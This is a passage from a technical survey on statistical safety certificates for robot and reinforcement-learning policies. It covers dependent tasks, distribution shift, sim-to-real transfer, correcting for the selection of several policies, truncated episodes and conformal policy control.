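Either guarantee can fail if the tasks are not independent, even if each comes from the right distribution. Suppose a tester draws ten buildings, runs one episode in each of ten rooms per building, and sees 100 successes. If the rooms were independent tasks, the lower bound on the success rate would be 97.0% at 95% confidence. But if the policy works either in every room of a building or in none, the tester has only ten independent results, and the valid bound is 74.1%. A task-level certificate that counts good rooms has the same problem. The tester can avoid it by drawing only one room from each building.

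A guarantee may also fail if conditions change after the test. *BOKBO* (2026) calibrates a rule for when a robot policy should refrain from acting, with a target of at most 5% safety violations among the actions it executes. The median violation rate was 2.7% under the original conditions and at most 4.4% under mild changes, such as a different selection of objects. It rose to 8.7% when one parameter left the calibrated range. *BOKBO* recommends calibrating over a slightly wider range than expected in deployment.

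### Correcting for a shift of known size

Let $D'$ be the distribution of tasks in deployment. The total variation distance between $D$ and $D'$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of tasks. If this distance is at most $d$, then

$$S_{D'}(B)\ge S_D(B)-d,\qquad \Pr_{D'}(G\ge t)\ge \Pr_D(G\ge t)-d .$$

The first inequality follows from the definition, because the tasks with $J\ge B$ form a set of tasks. The second holds because each task's probability that an episode scores at least $t$ is between 0 and 1, and the average of such a quantity can't fall by more than $d$. The confidence level stays the same. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves the same correction for both marginal conformal guarantees and those with a stated confidence.

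Policy B can lose the full $d$. If it fails only in night scenes, and their share rises from 10% to 25%, then $d$ is 15 percentage points. Both its chance of success in the next episode and its safety level fall from 90% to 75%. Even a small shift can exceed a strict limit on the failure rate. If a test certifies a failure rate of at most 0.1% and $d$ is 1%, the corrected limit is 1.1%, eleven times as high.

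In other cases the correction is far too pessimistic. If the floor in every real building is slightly more slippery than in any tested one, the two distributions have no tasks in common, so $d$ is 1 and the corrected bound guarantees nothing, although the policy may work almost as well as before. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that only a shift in the distribution of the policy's errors matters. Moving a robot's starting position farther from obstacles, for example, may leave that distribution largely unchanged.

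Slightly more slippery floors would barely change the chance that the next episode succeeds. But if every task's success rate was just above the threshold, the safety level could drop from 100% to zero, as in the earlier example. A task-level certificate therefore needs a margin in the threshold. If no task's success rate falls by more than two percentage points, a certificate for $B=92\%$ supports the same safety level at $B=90\%$.

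If the tester can bound only the average change in success rates, the earlier conversion for the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, applies. For example, if the average change is at most 0.2 points, the tester could certify a threshold five points higher than required and subtract four points from the safety level. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) uses this distance to extend scenario guarantees to changed patterns of electric-vehicle use. It notes that provable guarantees are extremely difficult to obtain without some connection between the old and new distributions.

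### Why the size of a shift is hard to know

Measuring a shift requires data from deployment, and with enough of it a tester could certify the policy directly. For example, a tester who sees 149 successes in 149 fresh deployment tasks can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate there is at most 2%. This is an episodic certificate, so the tester no longer needs the one from the old distribution. Estimating $d$ is even harder. When tasks vary continuously, samples from the two distributions generally share no tasks even if the distributions are identical, so without further assumptions the tester can't rule out $d=1$.

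Knowing what kind of change to expect helps a tester account for it in the guarantee. Suppose the tester certifies success rates of at least 99% by day and 90% at night, each with 97.5% confidence. Then, with 95% confidence, the success rate is at least $0.99-0.09w$ for every share $w$ of night scenes. GS and colleagues also combine certificates for different operating conditions into a region where all hold at once.

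Reweighting of this kind does not help if the same conditions start to produce different outcomes, for instance because a joint has worn out. *Available Guardrails* (2026) shows the difference in systems that answer a query only when their confidence is high enough. When the share of queries outside the system's scope rose to 30%, the precision of the old rule fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting restored it to 93.5% but reduced coverage to 45.5%. When the outcomes changed and the inputs did not, there was no input change for reweighting to correct. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time after 2,000 checks.

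### Moving from simulation to reality

Schnitzer and colleagues leave the transfer from simulation to reality for future work. Their certificates cover only new tasks from the same simulator, so even a perfect record in simulation does not bound the failure rate in real buildings.

One way to close the gap is to bound the simulator's error. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) computes a limit on the difference between simulated and real dynamics. The limit holds for every state at a specified confidence level, and it depends partly on how quickly the dynamics can change between neighbouring states. Badithela and colleagues instead run matched pairs of real and simulated trials, for example with the same object in the same starting position, and use the differences within each pair to correct the simulated average.

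*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) requires neither a limit on the error nor matched pairs. It tests each candidate value $\mu$ of the real average score with an imaginary gambler who starts with a wealth of 1. Before each real trial, the gambler bets on whether the score $y$ will be above or below $\mu$, and the trial multiplies the wealth by $1+\lambda(y-\mu)$, where $\lambda$ is the stake. If $\mu$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore rule out any $\mu$ for which the wealth reaches 20, and can stop at any time.

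The simulators only help to choose the stakes, so a bad simulator makes the interval wider but not invalid. Good simulators make the wealth grow faster for wrong values of $\mu$, which narrows the interval sooner. In Chen and Weng's experiments, the intervals were 51.6% narrower on average than those of existing methods, and 32.3% narrower with at most 30 real trials.

The result bounds an average. If each fresh task has one pass-or-fail episode, the bound is also an episodic guarantee, but it does not give a safety level. The real trials must still be drawn independently from the deployment conditions.

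### Choosing among tested policies

A policy that has memorised 100 training tasks could succeed in all of them and fail in all others. Fresh episodes in those 100 tasks would still give correct per-task bounds, but neither guarantee would hold for new tasks. The same problem arises when engineers study the failures in a test, adjust the policy and retest it on the same tasks.

Certifying several policies and keeping the best also makes errors more likely. Suppose a team tests 20 policies, each on its own 59 fresh tasks, and deploys one that passes all 59. For a single policy, 59 successes support a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. If all 20 policies have true success rates just below 95%, each has a 4.8% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 63%. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that selecting this way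 favours policies whose estimated risk happens to be too low.

A union bound corrects the error by allowing each of the 20 certificates an error probability of 0.25% instead of 5%, so the probability that any of them is wrong is at most 5%. A policy with a perfect record then needs 117 tasks instead of 59 to be certified. The bound holds even if all the policies are tested on the same tasks.

Task-level certificates need the same adjustment. With 100 tasks, 99% confidence and no lower bound below $B$, adjusting for 20 policies reduces the plain certificate's safety level from 94.8% to 92.0%. At $B=90\%$, a task with no failures then needs 123 episodes instead of 94.

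Alternatively, the team can choose the policy with one set of tasks and certify it with another. *Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) likewise requires either fresh data after the selection or a bound that covers every policy that could have been selected. If the team uses 58 shared tasks for the choice and 59 for the certificate, it needs 117 tasks but only 1,219 episodes, compared with 2,340 for testing every policy in all 117 tasks. But if the chosen policy fails the second test, the team can't give the runner-up another test at the full 5% error probability.

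A company that keeps updating its policy doesn't know how many tests it will run. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) starts from a schedule that gives test number $k$ an error probability of $\delta/(k(k+1))$. For $\delta=5\%$, the first three tests get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5%. Later tests would become very strict under this schedule, so when a new policy passes a test, the method carries that test's share of the error probability over to the next test.

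### Policies that change in use

A certificate for one policy does not automatically apply to its successor. Tangri and Calliess test a new policy before it acts in the real environment. They reweight the costs of episodes recorded with the current, safe policy, much as Chandak and colleagues reweight scores. The new policy replaces the current one only if an upper bound on its expected cost is within the limit.

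This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the simulator in which the new policy trained. But it requires the weights to stay below a known maximum, because the method cuts off larger ones, which can make a dangerous policy look safer than it is. The guarantee concerns expected cost in that one environment, so it doesn't cover new tasks.

*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) bounds how much a change of policy can increase the failure rate. Suppose that in every state the new policy is at most $c$ times as likely as the old one to take any given action. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the probability of any sequence of events then grows by a factor of at most $c^T$, and so does the failure rate. For $c=1.01$, this factor is 2.7 after 100 steps but about 21,000 after 1,000, so the bound is useful only for short episodes or tiny changes.

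A factor of 2.7 raises the upper bound on the episodic failure rate from 1% to 2.7%. The same factor applies within each task, so a task-level certificate for $B=99\%$ becomes one for $B=97.3\%$ with the same safety level.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an offset to the old policy's threshold instead. This requires a limit on how much the update can change the score from any starting state.

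Some policies learn while they are in use, for example by keeping notes on earlier attempts. If such a policy starts a new task in the state that the tester certified, its first episode still matches the test. By the fiftieth episode, the policy may have become better or worse, so a single number $J$ no longer describes its performance in the task. An episodic guarantee for the first episode does not cover the fiftieth, and a task-level guarantee for the initial policy does not cover the average performance over all fifty.

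A tester can certify such a policy by treating its learning rule as part of the policy. In each fresh task, the policy starts from its initial state and learns for $k$ episodes, and the tester counts the whole run as one success or failure. The episodic methods then give a guarantee for the next user's first $k$ episodes. This works only if the policy is reset to its initial state before each new task.

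### Choosing the threshold after the test

Schnitzer and colleagues plot certified safety levels for a range of thresholds. As with thresholds on episode scores, the 99% confidence applies to each point separately but not to the whole curve. With ten points, the chance that at least one certified level is false could be as high as 10%.

For a band that holds at every threshold at once, the per-task lower bounds need no change, because a true lower bound on $J$ is true whatever $B$ is. Only the step from the sampled tasks to the whole distribution needs a wider margin. With $k(B)$ for the number of lower bounds below $B$, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives

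$$S(B)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{k(B)}{n}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(1/(\delta-n\beta)\big)}{2n}}\quad\text{for every }B,$$

with overall confidence $1-\delta$. If the customer needs only a few thresholds, a union bound over them is much tighter. The table gives the highest certifiable safety level for 100 tasks with $\delta=0.01$ and $\beta=0.00005$, when every lower bound reaches the threshold.

| Thresholds covered | Certified safety level |
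|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | 94.8% |
| Ten, fixed in advance | 92.7% |
| All | 83.7% |

Ten thresholds are usually enough, since a certificate for 90% also covers every lower threshold.

A tester with no threshold in mind can instead decide beforehand how many tasks to discard. If they discard none, $B$ is the lowest of the per-task bounds, and the plain certificate's 94.8% still holds. For an episodic guarantee, the tester can likewise decide beforehand the rank of the score that becomes $t$.

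### Episodes cut short

For episodes with no fixed end, Schnitzer and colleagues require a score that later steps cannot lower. With $G^*_h$ for the score computed after step $h$, this means that

$$G^*_h\le G\quad\text{for every episode and every }h,$$

which they call monotonicity. Without this condition, an episode could go arbitrarily badly after the recording stops, and no finite test could give a lower bound.

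Scoring 1 for reaching a goal at any time satisfies the condition, because an episode that stops before the goal scores 0, and continuing it could only raise the score. Scoring 1 for never crashing violates it, because the robot might crash just after the recording ends. A tester can therefore certify that a robot will not crash in its first 1,000 steps, but not that it will never crash.

Total reward satisfies the condition if no reward is negative. If rewards can be negative but never fall below a known $r_{\min}<0$, the tester can assume the worst about all later steps. With a discount factor $\gamma$, which reduces the weight of later rewards, the adjusted score is

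$$G^*_h=\sum_{i=0}^{h}\gamma^i r_i+\frac{\gamma^{h+1}}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\min}.$$

For $\gamma=0.99$ and $r_{\min}=-1$, this deducts 36.6 points after 100 steps but only 0.7 after 500. Longer recordings therefore make the adjustment almost negligible.

The tester uses the adjusted score for both guarantees, comparing it with $t$ in the episodic case and averaging it over each task's episodes in the task-level case. Without the adjustment, bad episodes could count as good, and per-task bounds could exceed the true performance. Running more episodes of the same length would not correct either error.

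Schnitzer and colleagues also suggest adding $|r_{\min}|$ to every reward so that none is negative. If the tester raises the threshold by $|r_{\min}|/(1-\gamma)$, this is equivalent to the worst-case deduction. The shift can fail when episodes end early. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches its goal, which ends the episode. After the shift, every step scores 0, so a fast robot and a slow one get the same total.

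### Guarantees without a fixed policy or a task distribution

Conformal policy control, a method by Prinster and colleagues, makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. It starts with a safe policy whose risk is already acceptable and an optimised policy that may be too risky. It then limits how much more likely any action may be under the deployed policy than under the safe one. The deployed policy behaves like the safe one when this limit is low and more like the optimised one as the limit rises. The method tries increasingly high limits, estimates the risk of each by reweighting past data, and stops before the estimate plus a safety margin exceeds the tolerated risk $\alpha$.

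For losses between 0 and 1, Prinster and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss of the next action}]\ \le\ \alpha+\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,s,$$

where $s$ measures how sensitive the chosen limit is to replacing one calibration observation. For $\alpha=0.1$ and $s=0.05$, the expected loss is at most 0.145.

If the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, this is a marginal episodic guarantee. It bounds the chance that the next action, in a randomly drawn situation, violates the constraint. It has no separate confidence level and gives no safety level for individual situations. It requires the distribution of situations to stay the same. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which the experiments only approximate because computing the exact ones would take too long.

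Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, use "certificate" differently. Their certificate is a function that gives a number to every state in a sequence of similar tasks, such as driving a car to a goal that moves a little further each time. The number must be non-negative in safe states, negative in unsafe ones, and lower with each step towards the goal and from one task to the next. They train a neural network to approximate this function from demonstrations in the first four or five tasks.

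If a function satisfies all the conditions for a set of demonstrations, then every one of those demonstrations provably reaches its goal safely. This guarantee does not cover other runs. In experiments with 6 or 15 unseen tasks, agents that violated the conditions in fewer states generally solved more tasks.

This result is a correlation, not a bound on the chance of success. The unseen tasks are the next ones in the sequence rather than random draws, and the environments are deterministic. The runs already show whether an agent reached its goal, so the violation count is most useful for finding where in a run the agent went wrong.
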